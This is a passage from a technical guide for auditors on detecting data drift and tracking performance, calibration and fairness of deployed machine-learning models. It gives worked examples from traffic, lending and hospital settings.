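Rare categories also cause problems. If a bin's share falls from 2% to 0.1%, that bin alone adds 0.057 to the PSI, and an empty bin makes the formula undefined. For small categories, Ba recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that has an upper limit and can handle empty bins. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that the measure is also less sensitive to shifts.

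The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test* needs no bins. For every value z, the analyst finds the share of each sample that lies at or below z, and then takes the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_baseline(z) − F_live(z)|

In the credit-score example, the cumulative shares at the three bin boundaries are 25%, 50% and 75% for the baseline and 15%, 35% and 65% for the live data. The largest gap at these boundaries is 15 percentage points, so D is at least 15 points. The 5% limit for large samples is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), or 13.6 points for two samples of 200, so the test would detect drift. But the test examines only one numerical feature at a time. If high incomes used to go with older applicants and now go with younger ones, it could miss the change because the distributions of age and income might each look the same as before.

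*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole cases. The analyst chooses a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two cases are, from near 1 for almost identical cases to near 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the live data − 2 × average similarity between the two

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar cases are within the baseline and live groups with how similar they are across the two groups. If nothing has changed, live cases resemble baseline cases as much as they resemble each other, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 and 0.62 within the two groups and 0.50 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.22. To judge whether that is large, the analyst pools the cases, randomly reassigns them to two groups of the original sizes, recalculates MMD², and repeats this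 many times. If only 8 of 1,000 reshuffles give 0.22 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. The result depends heavily on the kernel, which is the function used to measure similarity, and comparing every pair of cases is slow for large samples.

A *domain classifier* detects drift by trying to tell baseline cases from live ones. The analyst labels baseline cases "old" and live cases "new", trains the classifier on half of them, and tests it on the other half. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that finds no difference will be right about half the time. If it gets 232 of 400 test cases right, or 58%, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is below one in 1,000. The analyst can then examine the cases it most confidently labelled "new", which often show what has changed.

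### False alarms from repeated testing

An operator who tests 50 features every day at the 5% level should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day when nothing has changed. If the features are independent, 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% of days will have at least one false alarm. Staff soon stop reading these alarms and may then miss a real one.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 50 features is then tested at the 0.1% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm that day to 5% or less but makes real drift harder to detect. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/K) × 5%, and flags the first k features. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.02. Their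 limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, so the procedure flags three features (assuming the remaining p-values exceed their limits), while Bonferroni would flag only one. However, on average, up to 5% of the features flagged by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure may be false alarms.

Both corrections account for testing many features on one day, but not for repeating the tests every day. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day would still raise false alarms on about 18 days a year, on average. Rechecking a sample as it grows causes a similar problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate, rechecking it up to 100 times as data accumulated. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time at any single check, but the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

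### Sequential methods

Sequential detectors take repeated checking into account. One of the oldest, the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), adds up small excesses over a target until they amount to something. For a measurement zₜ in period t,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − μ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

Here μ is the target and k is a small allowance for noise. The operator raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) used CUSUM to monitor the gap between demographic groups in their rates of positive predictions, with μ = 0.1, k = 0.01 and h = 0.1. If the gap stays at 0.14, each period adds 0.03 and the alarm comes in the fourth period. A constant gap of 0.105 would never trigger the alarm. Narla tested the monitor on simulated regressions in corrected models, so the results show that it can work but don't measure how often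 deployed models regress.

CUSUM requires the operator to choose a target in advance. *ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, compares recent data with slightly older data instead. It keeps a window of recent measurements, such as a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one, and repeatedly tries cutting the window into an older part of n₀ measurements and a newer part of n₁. In its original form, it raises an alarm and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

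ε = √[½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ)]

where δ controls the false-alarm rate. With 500 measurements in each part and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.15. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% would go undetected until the window had grown. Common software versions use a tighter limit that accounts for the variance of the data.

*Test martingales* limit false alarms however often the operator checks. They treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, start from the size of the model's error on each new case and rank it against earlier errors. The resulting p-value is the share of errors at least as large, so a small p-value marks an unusually bad prediction. With no drift, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A simple bet on small p-values starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each case by

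1 − (p − 0.5)

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. With no drift the average factor is 1, so the money has no tendency to grow. Under *Ville's inequality*, a theorem from 1939, the probability of ever reaching c times the starting sum is then at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 times the starting sum therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. If drift made every p-value 0.1, the money would pass that level after 14 cases. WATCH combines several such bets because nobody knows in advance which way the errors will move.

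Podkopaev and Ramdas achieve the same kind of lifetime guarantee with confidence bounds that stay valid under continuous checking. Their test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the live error rate exceeds the upper bound on the baseline error rate by more than a chosen tolerance, so changes in the data that do not noticeably increase errors do not set it off. The test requires true outcomes for at least some live cases, though these can arrive late.

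Limiting the probability of a false alarm over a detector's lifetime makes it slower to detect drift. Many operators instead set a minimum *average run length*, the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) covers both options. The alarm threshold is 1/α for a lifetime false-alarm probability of α, and γ for an average run length of at least γ cases. Auditors should convert run lengths into calendar time, because a system that handles 1,000 cases a day with an average run length of 20,000 cases could have a false alarm every 20 days on average.

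Prinster and colleagues compared detection delays on three datasets with simulated concept drift, allowing a 1% lifetime chance of a false alarm. WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases after the change to raise an alarm, whereas the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. The comparison somewhat favours WATCH, because it only has to establish that the data have changed in a way it cannot adjust for, while the other method has to establish that errors have risen. When both methods were set to an average run length of 20,000 and checked after every case, the difference shrank, and it disappeared on the bicycle-hire data (156 cases against 154). An early version of the paper left out an assumption that one of its theorems needs. Prinster and colleagues have added it and say the experiments still stand.

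WATCH also tries to diagnose the cause of an alarm by running another martingale on the inputs alone. An alarm from only the main detector suggests concept drift. If both raise alarms, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for. That diagnosis could miss concept drift when inputs and outcomes change together, as they probably did for traffic in 2020.

### Text and images

Comparing two sets of photographs pixel by pixel reveals little about their content, and text has no natural bins. Analysts therefore usually pass each input through a neural network that turns it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. They can then apply MMD or a domain classifier to the embeddings, or a KS test to each number. Testing each number separately brings back the problem of repeated testing. An embedding of 768 numbers, each tested at the 5% level, would produce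 about 38 false alarms per check on average.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) set the pattern for this work with an early study, *Failing Loudly*. They used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects such as aeroplanes and cats. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images by adding noise, rotating and shifting them, or making adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They also removed some or all images of one class to simulate label shift. They combined various ways of reducing each image to fewer numbers with different statistical tests, and measured how often each combination detected the shift at the 5% significance level. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that four of the combinations detected, by the number of live images available.

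| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities from an image classifier, KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Embeddings from an untrained network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall used the probabilities that an ordinary classifier assigns to each class, so an operator could apply it to a model already in service without building anything new. The KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected just over half of the small ones.

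Rabanser and colleagues also tested the original split between training and test images in the digit collection, which most people had assumed to be random. They found a real difference, partly because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The difference did not harm the classifier, so a detector can correctly report a change that staff have no useful way to act on.

Any method that compresses the input can hide an important change. If the embedding network gives nearly the same numbers to an X-ray with a faint fracture and one without, no test on the embeddings will detect that fractures have become more common. The baseline must also record the version of the embedding network, because replacing the network will make every input appear to have changed. By contrast, a change to a hosted language model can alter the system's outputs while the users' inputs stay the same.

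### How the detectors compare

*Failing Loudly* tested each shift once, whereas operators check every day. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring using US census data with 14 features. When there was no drift, PSI with 10 bins and a limit of 0.2 raised false alarms on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 cases, and on 29 days with batches of 100. The average fell to 1.6 days with 200 cases and was close to zero with 300 or more.

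The noise formula explains much of this. Against a large baseline, the expected PSI for a ten-bin feature with 50 cases is 9/50 = 0.18, just under the limit, and any of the 14 features can exceed it. But with 100 cases, the formula predicts an alarm on only about 7 days if a single feature can trigger one. The census data contain rare categories, which could explain the remaining alarms.

When Singh shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years, the KS test did best, raising an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. The domain classifier reached 46% at most, and MMD detected almost nothing at its default settings, probably because a change in one feature out of 14 barely affects the overall similarity of cases. Singh's conclusion that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms is less secure, because the detailed results list the same number with and without it. The experiment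 used one dataset and five random repetitions, so the exact batch sizes may not carry over to other systems.

Detectors that monitor a model's errors differ in how quickly they detect drift, how many changes they miss and how often they raise false alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten of them, including ADWIN and CUSUM, on 16 data streams with known change points. The detectors generally did worse when drift was gradual, and their ranking depended on the model whose errors they monitored. In a preliminary test on one stream with gradual drift, DDM, which tracks rises in the error rate, had the best overall score with one simple model and the worst with another. On the same stream, with the first of those models, ADWIN detected changes after an average of 518 cases and CUSUM after 2,858. ADWIN missed 40% of the changes and CUSUM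 missed 60%, but ADWIN gave a false alarm about every 9,700 cases, compared with about every 91,000 for CUSUM. An operator could reasonably prefer either, depending on how much harm a missed change would do and how much work a false alarm would create.

Comparing detectors at their default settings can mislead, since a more sensitive setting produces both more detections and more false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) therefore first adjusts each detector to give no false alarms on stable data. DDM and a variant of it still gave false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, avoided them only at a threshold where it missed every change in one standard test stream. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in that stream. A betting method similar to a test martingale gave no false alarms, but its detection delay was 20% longer.

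The adjusted error-based detectors also raised alarms under pure covariate shift. *What Changed?* counts this as a wrong diagnosis, because an alarm from these detectors implies that the operator should retrain the model. An auditor might judge the alarms less harshly, since covariate shift alone nearly doubled the average error in the traffic example, and the operator would want to know that. Retraining with more midday trips might also help.

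All these comparisons use simulated changes or prepared datasets, and evidence from working systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live use. For generative AI, the evidence came mainly from industry sources and vendors' claims. An auditor therefore has to test a detector on the operator's own data rather than rely on the detector's reputation.

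### How an auditor tests a drift detector

The auditor begins by rerunning the detector on stored data with the recorded baseline and settings. The alarms should match the operator's log, apart from small differences if the method uses random reshuffling. An alarm that appears in the rerun but not in the log may mean somebody changed the threshold or deleted the record.

The rerun also shows which baseline the detector uses. Some operators compare each month with the one before, which can hide slow drift. If the rush-hour share of trips falls by one percentage point a month, it will drop from 80% to 56% in two years, but each monthly comparison will show only a one-point change. A fixed baseline avoids this but can produce alarms about seasonal changes, for example when the detector compares December traffic with a July baseline. The auditor can ask for both comparisons, with the fixed baseline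 taken from the same season as the data being checked.

To measure false alarms, the auditor needs data without drift. The auditor can build artificial months by drawing whole days at random from a period when the system worked well. Drawing whole days preserves the daily traffic pattern, which sampling individual trips would destroy. If the detector raises 30 false alarms in 200 artificial months, the operator can expect nearly two a year. Because random drawing removes longer patterns such as school holidays, the auditor should also run the detector on a period without drift, keeping the days in their original order.

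The auditor then injects a known shift. Its size should come from the operator's own acceptable range, because a huge shift would make the detector look better than it is. The traffic model's error is 2 minutes for rush-hour trips and 8 for midday trips, so its average error reaches the operator's five-minute review limit when the rush-hour share falls to 50%. The auditor can resample stored trips to lower the share from 80% to 50%, starting on a random day, and repeat this 100 times. The share should fall at once in some runs and over two months in others, because gradual drift is harder to detect.

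A separate test covers concept drift. The auditor leaves the inputs unchanged and adds, say, ten minutes to the recorded journey times on certain roads. A detector that monitors errors should respond, but one that uses only inputs should raise no more alarms than it did without drift, which shows the operator what its monitoring cannot detect.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) offers suitable measures for the results:

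- *Episode recall* is the share of injected shifts that the detector finds within a set period, counting several alarms for the same shift as one detection.
- *Normalized detection time* is the average delay divided by the longest acceptable delay.
- *False-alarm rate* is the number of false alarms per unit of time.

Suppose the detector finds 84 of 100 injected shifts within the 14 days allowed, after an average of 6 days. Its recall is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 91%, and its normalized detection time is 6/14 = 0.43. The detection time covers only the shifts it found, so a detector that found one shift in ten immediately and missed the rest would have a detection time of zero. The auditor therefore has to report both figures, along with the false-alarm rate at the same settings. If the operator adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, the auditor should repeat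 the test on fresh data.

Recall also shows how much weight to give a year without alarms. Ba suggests treating a negative result as uninformative if the test had less than an 80% chance of detecting the smallest change that matters. More live data will not fix this if the baseline sample is too small, as with the launch test in the previous section. Mild drift also takes longer to find. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method takes longer, on average, to detect smaller increases in a model's error.

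When a detector needs true outcomes, the auditor has to add the wait for those outcomes to the detector's own delay. If the traffic model's detector needs 6 days of data and journey times are available the same evening, the operator will learn of the drift within a week. A lender whose detector needs 6 days of data on defaults, each of which takes 12 months to confirm, will learn of drift more than a year after it begins.

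## Performance measures that stay valid over time

After a drift alarm, the operator has to find out whether the system now performs worse, and the answer can depend on the measure. Accuracy can hold steady while the system misses a growing share of the cases it is meant to detect, and precision can fall sharply even though the model works as well as it did at launch. An auditor therefore needs to know what can change a measure before interpreting its trend.

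### Prevalence

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients who are about to deteriorate. Its *sensitivity*, the share of deteriorating patients that it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of other patients that it leaves unflagged, is 90%. If *prevalence*, the share of all patients who deteriorate, is 10%, then out of every 1,000 patients the model flags 80 of the 100 who deteriorate and 90 of the other 900. If prevalence falls to 2%, it flags 16 of the 20 who deteriorate and 98 of the other 980.

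| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |
| Accuracy (share of all patients classified correctly) | 890/1,000 = 89% | 898/1,000 = 89.8% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 90% | 98% |

Nurses used to find a deteriorating patient behind nearly every second alert, and now they find one behind every seventh. They may stop responding, yet accuracy has gone up. The reason is that accuracy is a weighted average, with prevalence π as the weight:

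accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

When prevalence is low, sensitivity has little effect on accuracy. With a prevalence of 2% and a specificity of 90%, if the model's sensitivity halved from 80% to 40%, its accuracy would be 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 89%, the same as at launch. The model would miss 12 of every 20 deteriorating patients, but a dashboard that showed only accuracy would look normal.

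Figures like these are common for rare outcomes. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on surgical records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In the 2013 test data, their model for predicting death within 30 days flagged 82% of the patients who died, but only 3.7% of the patients it flagged died. The model was 78% accurate, while predicting that every patient would survive would have been about 99% accurate.

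Precision, accuracy and the *negative predictive value* (the share of unflagged patients who stay well) all depend on prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity do not, provided that patients who deteriorate and patients who stay well each look the same as before. The same is true of the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used the AUROC to follow models over time because neither incidence nor the choice of cut-off affects it. Because the AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, it cannot show that the cut-off has become unsuitable.

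When prevalence changes, the mix of cases often changes too. If prevalence falls because the sickest patients now go to another hospital, the remaining cases are milder and harder to recognise, so sensitivity and AUROC may also fall. For each period, an auditor should ask for the numbers of correct flags, incorrect flags, correct non-flags and incorrect non-flags. Anyone can use these four counts to recalculate the measures that depend on the cut-off.

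### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens. Among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% should deteriorate. Calibration matters wherever staff act on the probability itself, and a change in prevalence can ruin it without affecting the AUROC. If prevalence goes from π₀ to π₁ and patients of each kind look the same as before, then

true odds = predicted odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

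A fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% multiplies each patient's odds by 0.18. A patient whose risk the model estimates at 50% now has a true risk of about 16%. The ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUROC does not change.

To describe miscalibration, analysts usually fit a line to the logarithms of the odds:

log(true odds) = a + b × log(predicted odds)

With perfect calibration, a is 0 and b is 1. If only a has moved, the model over- or underestimates risk for everyone. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a slope b below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% to a true risk of 25%. Changing one constant in the model can bring a back to 0, but changes in the weights of individual predictors require refitting.

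Better care can make a model less accurate over time, just as worse data can. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that the logistic EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, quickly went out of date because patients' outcomes improved. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined a Polish intensive care registry from 2010 to 2020. The association with death had changed for 15 of 37 factors, even after adjustment for the others. A model built on the earlier data still ranked later patients well and its calibration slope stayed near 1, but it predicted too many deaths. The changes in individual factors had partly cancelled out, so correcting the model's constant might have been enough. An auditor shouldn't assume that this result from one registry applies elsewhere.

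Correcting calibration can make another measure worse. Davis and colleagues recalibrated their model for hospital readmission six times over ten years. This restored its calibration and accuracy but left its sensitivity below the starting level, whereas sensitivity rose in the model that was not recalibrated. The likely reason is that readmissions had become rarer. Recalibration therefore lowered the predicted risks, and fewer patients exceeded the fixed cut-off. An operator who recalibrates a model should review the cut-off at the same time.

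### Outcomes that arrive late or only for some cases

All these measures need ground truth, which is often missing. Naveed and colleagues found this problem in 15 of the 94 sources they reviewed. True outcomes came late, never came, or were lost because somebody had acted on the prediction.

Late outcomes can distort an audit as well as delay it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 loans default within a year, but only 20 default in the first six months. An operator who compares loans made a year ago with loans made six months ago will see the default rate fall from 5% to 2%, although nothing has improved. The auditor can avoid this error by comparing both groups at the same age.

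*Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for cases the system or its users selected. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date or committed another crime. The survey also cites research on credit models in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

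Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default, so its records show a default rate of 5%. If it had approved everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 3.5% (if none of the 300 rejected applicants defaulted) to 33.5% (if all of them did). If the lender's model starts rejecting an extra 100 reliable customers, no error appears in the records. Retraining doesn't help either. In a toy example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only applicants who turn out well, so retraining on accepted applicants pushes it to its most extreme setting, and none of the new data contradict it.

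Analysts can narrow the range of possible values by assuming that rejected applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same records. That assumption is doubtful when the decision-maker knew something that isn't in the records, as when a judge detains a defendant because of how he behaved in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the data may support only a range of values, and an auditor should report that range.

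The remedy depends on whether someone can still find out the truth. For the screening tool in the earlier sections, staff can simply read some of the 9,000 documents a month that the tool did not flag. Misses are rare, so it pays to sample more heavily where they are likely. Suppose 1,000 of these documents scored just below the cut-off and staff read 300 of them, finding 9 misses. They also read 600 of the 8,000 with lower scores and find one. Scaling up each group gives

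1,000 × 9/300 + 8,000 × 1/600 ≈ 43 misses

The tool correctly flagged 460 documents, so its sensitivity is about 460/503, or 91%. At $3 a document, the check costs $2,700. The estimate is rough, since one more miss among the low-scoring documents would add 13 to the total.

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. To learn about the applicants it would normally reject, it can approve a small random share of them and accept the losses as a cost of measurement. In medicine, such an experiment may be unthinkable. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore uses ordinary measures for patients whose outcome is certain and experts' estimates for the rest. Because those estimates are opinions,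 an auditor should report the two sets of results separately.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction is *performative* if it affects the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of some US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the predictions look wrong.

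*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure holds, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The effect can be large. At 10% prevalence, the hospital model from the start of this section flags 170 of 1,000 patients, of whom 80 would deteriorate without treatment. Suppose staff treat all 170 and prevent 60% of those cases, or 48. Then 32 flagged patients still deteriorate, as do the 20 whom the model missed. Measured precision falls from 47% to 32/170, or 19%, and measured sensitivity from 80% to 32/52, or 62%, even though the model is as good as before and has helped 48 patients. If treatment prevented all 80 cases, both figures would be zero.

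*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity then fell about 40% below its true value, and measured precision fell about 65% below. An operator who trusted those figures might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Retraining on the new records is also risky, because the model may learn that patients who need treatment are safe without it.

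The opposite error, in which a model's measured performance improves because its use harms patients, is worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it better. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and that when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours reduces their six-month survival to 20%. The AUROC of a model that uses only tumour growth then rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because withholding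 treatment has made more of its predictions of early death come true.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. Under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed any outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. It is still enough to show that stable performance after launch does not prove a system is doing good.

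Several remedies exist, each with a cost.

- *Random holdouts.* The operator withholds the model's output for randomly chosen cases and measures performance on those. Withholding one alert in ten would give only 17 flagged patients per 1,000, and a precision of 47% with a margin of 24 percentage points either way. A margin of 5 points takes about 380 withheld alerts. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, show how to balance the harm to held-out people against the value of better predictions for everyone else. With a well-chosen holdout, total cost grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times larger costs about four times as much.
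- *Pauses and trials.* Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that a hospital can pause an intervention, though it may then have to redeploy the team that delivers it. A randomised trial keeps the team at work and leaves an untreated control group on which to test the model. Their method also reweights the treated group to mimic untreated patients, and in their experiments it picked the better of two models more reliably than the control group alone.
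- *Causal correction.* The operator estimates how many cases the treatment prevented and adds them back. If treatment cut the risk of the 170 flagged patients by an average of 28 percentage points, it prevented about 48 cases, and precision returns to (32 + 48)/170 = 47%. If the analyst wrongly puts the effect at 20 points, the answer is 39%. Ansari and colleagues recovered the true figures in simulations, but their method needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can distort.
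- *Final outcomes.* The operator tracks what the programme is for, such as deaths among all patients, flagged or not. This would expose the radiotherapy policy. But outcomes also change with the season and with other treatments, and they may fail to improve because staff ignore a perfectly good model.

Random holdouts give the clearest evidence, but withholding a model's warnings may put patients at risk once clinicians rely on them. Reweighting existing records can't replace a holdout if the hospital treats everyone above a fixed score, because there are no untreated high-risk patients to compare with. A pause or a small holdout is easiest to defend early, while it is still uncertain whether the model helps, so the hospital should decide whether to use one in its monitoring plan before launch.

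### Estimating accuracy without labels

When outcomes are missing, operators can estimate performance from the model's outputs and an older labelled dataset. The table lists the main approaches and the assumption behind each.

| Method | What the analyst does | What has to stay true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Averages the model's own probabilities of being right | The probabilities are still calibrated |
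| Average thresholded confidence | Counts live cases above a confidence level chosen on labelled data | Confidence still relates to errors as it did in the labelled data |
| Importance weighting | Gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble live ones | P(y \| x) is unchanged, and the labelled data include every kind of live case |
| Prevalence estimation | Works out the new prevalence from the model's outputs | P(x \| y) is unchanged |
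| Model disagreement | Measures how often separately trained models differ | The models do not all make the same mistakes |

Saurabh Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence in 2022, and it became a standard point of comparison. If a model gets 90% of labelled cases right, the analyst finds the confidence level that 90% of all the labelled cases exceed, say 0.72. If only 82% of live cases exceed 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

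In the traffic forecasts, rush-hour trips fell from 80% of the total to 30%, so importance weighting gives each labelled rush-hour trip a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each midday trip 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average error is 6.2 minutes, which is correct if only the mix of trips has changed. If journey times have changed too, the method still gives 6.2 minutes, because it uses the old journey times. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) confirms that such methods commonly assume P(y | x) is unchanged, and also tries to handle shifts that occur alongside data faults.

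Prevalence estimation fails in an instructive way. The hospital model at first flagged 17% of patients, and now flags 11.4%. If sensitivity is still 80% and specificity 90%, the new prevalence must be

(0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 2%

But the model would also flag 11.4% of patients if prevalence had stayed at 10% and its sensitivity had fallen to 24%. In the first case fewer patients are deteriorating, while in the second the model misses 76 of every 100 who are. The flag rate alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the analyst has to assume that one of them hasn't happened. More refined methods use the full set of probabilities, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still assumes that P(x | y) stays the same, which it describes as assuming no concept drift.

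Recent work makes the estimates more reliable under some changes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. In the scenarios tested, the estimation error did not clearly grow as the detector's predicted labels drifted. Using the training mix as the reference would probably give misleading estimates if the true mix of targets changed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) belongs to a line of research on disagreement between models, which is a useful sign of unfamiliar inputs. However, models trained on the same outdated data can agree and all be wrong.

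Even when refined, these methods cannot detect pure concept drift, and neither can drift detectors that use only inputs. Pure concept drift changes neither the live inputs nor the old labels, so the performance estimate does not change. An auditor can check how far to trust a method by running it on past months whose outcomes are now known, preferably including one with a known problem. Good results on those months do not guarantee that the method will remain accurate under a kind of change they did not contain.

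### Fairness over time

A system that treated groups equally at launch may not do so later, and an overall measure can hide the change. Davis and colleagues followed their three surgical models from 2014 to 2023, using records of about 1.6 million operations. Accuracy in predicting pneumonia fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. Updating the model on the whole population improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened.

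Different fairness measures can also move in opposite directions. In the same pneumonia model, the calibration gap between men and women narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. The calibration gap narrowed because calibration deteriorated for men and stayed stable for women. Since a gap can narrow without predictions improving for either group, auditors should look at each group's own figures as well as the gap.

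Narla reports a more extreme case using data from Lending Club, an online lender. The model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the quarter of borrowers with the lowest incomes as for the quarter with the highest. A fairness correction brought this ratio to 0.97, close to parity. It did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%, although about 20% defaulted.

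Some groups are too small to show a decline in performance. The later surgical data include 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, about three of these patients would die each quarter. If the model's sensitivity for this group is 80%, it will miss at least two of three deaths about 10% of the time through chance alone, so one bad quarter is weak evidence of a decline. Even two years of data, with about 24 deaths, would leave a margin of error of 16 percentage points. Davis and colleagues restricted their racial comparison to Black and white patients for this reason.

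Small groups can also make a gap appear where none exists. In one of Narla's tests, on the COMPAS data, the largest difference in error rates between racial groups was 1.000, the maximum possible. The test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the difference to 0.296. Leaving such groups out makes the figure more stable, but it also means nobody monitors them. An auditor can pool several years of data for a small group, state the smallest decline the data could reveal, and read individual cases.

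Missing outcomes also make fairness harder to measure. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that an auditor can compare selection rates straight away, using only the decisions and people's demographic details. Comparing error rates requires outcomes, which a lender, for example, has only for the people it approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses using a second model to fill in the missing outcomes. The fairness result then depends on that model being right about people whose outcomes nobody has seen.

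### Tests and graders for language models

Operators of language models often measure quality with a fixed set of questions, which can become less useful over time. One reason is *saturation*, where models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose a test has 490 easy questions and 10 hard ones. A model that answers every easy question and 8 of the hard ones correctly scores 99.6%. If an update halves its success on hard questions, the score falls to 98.8%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

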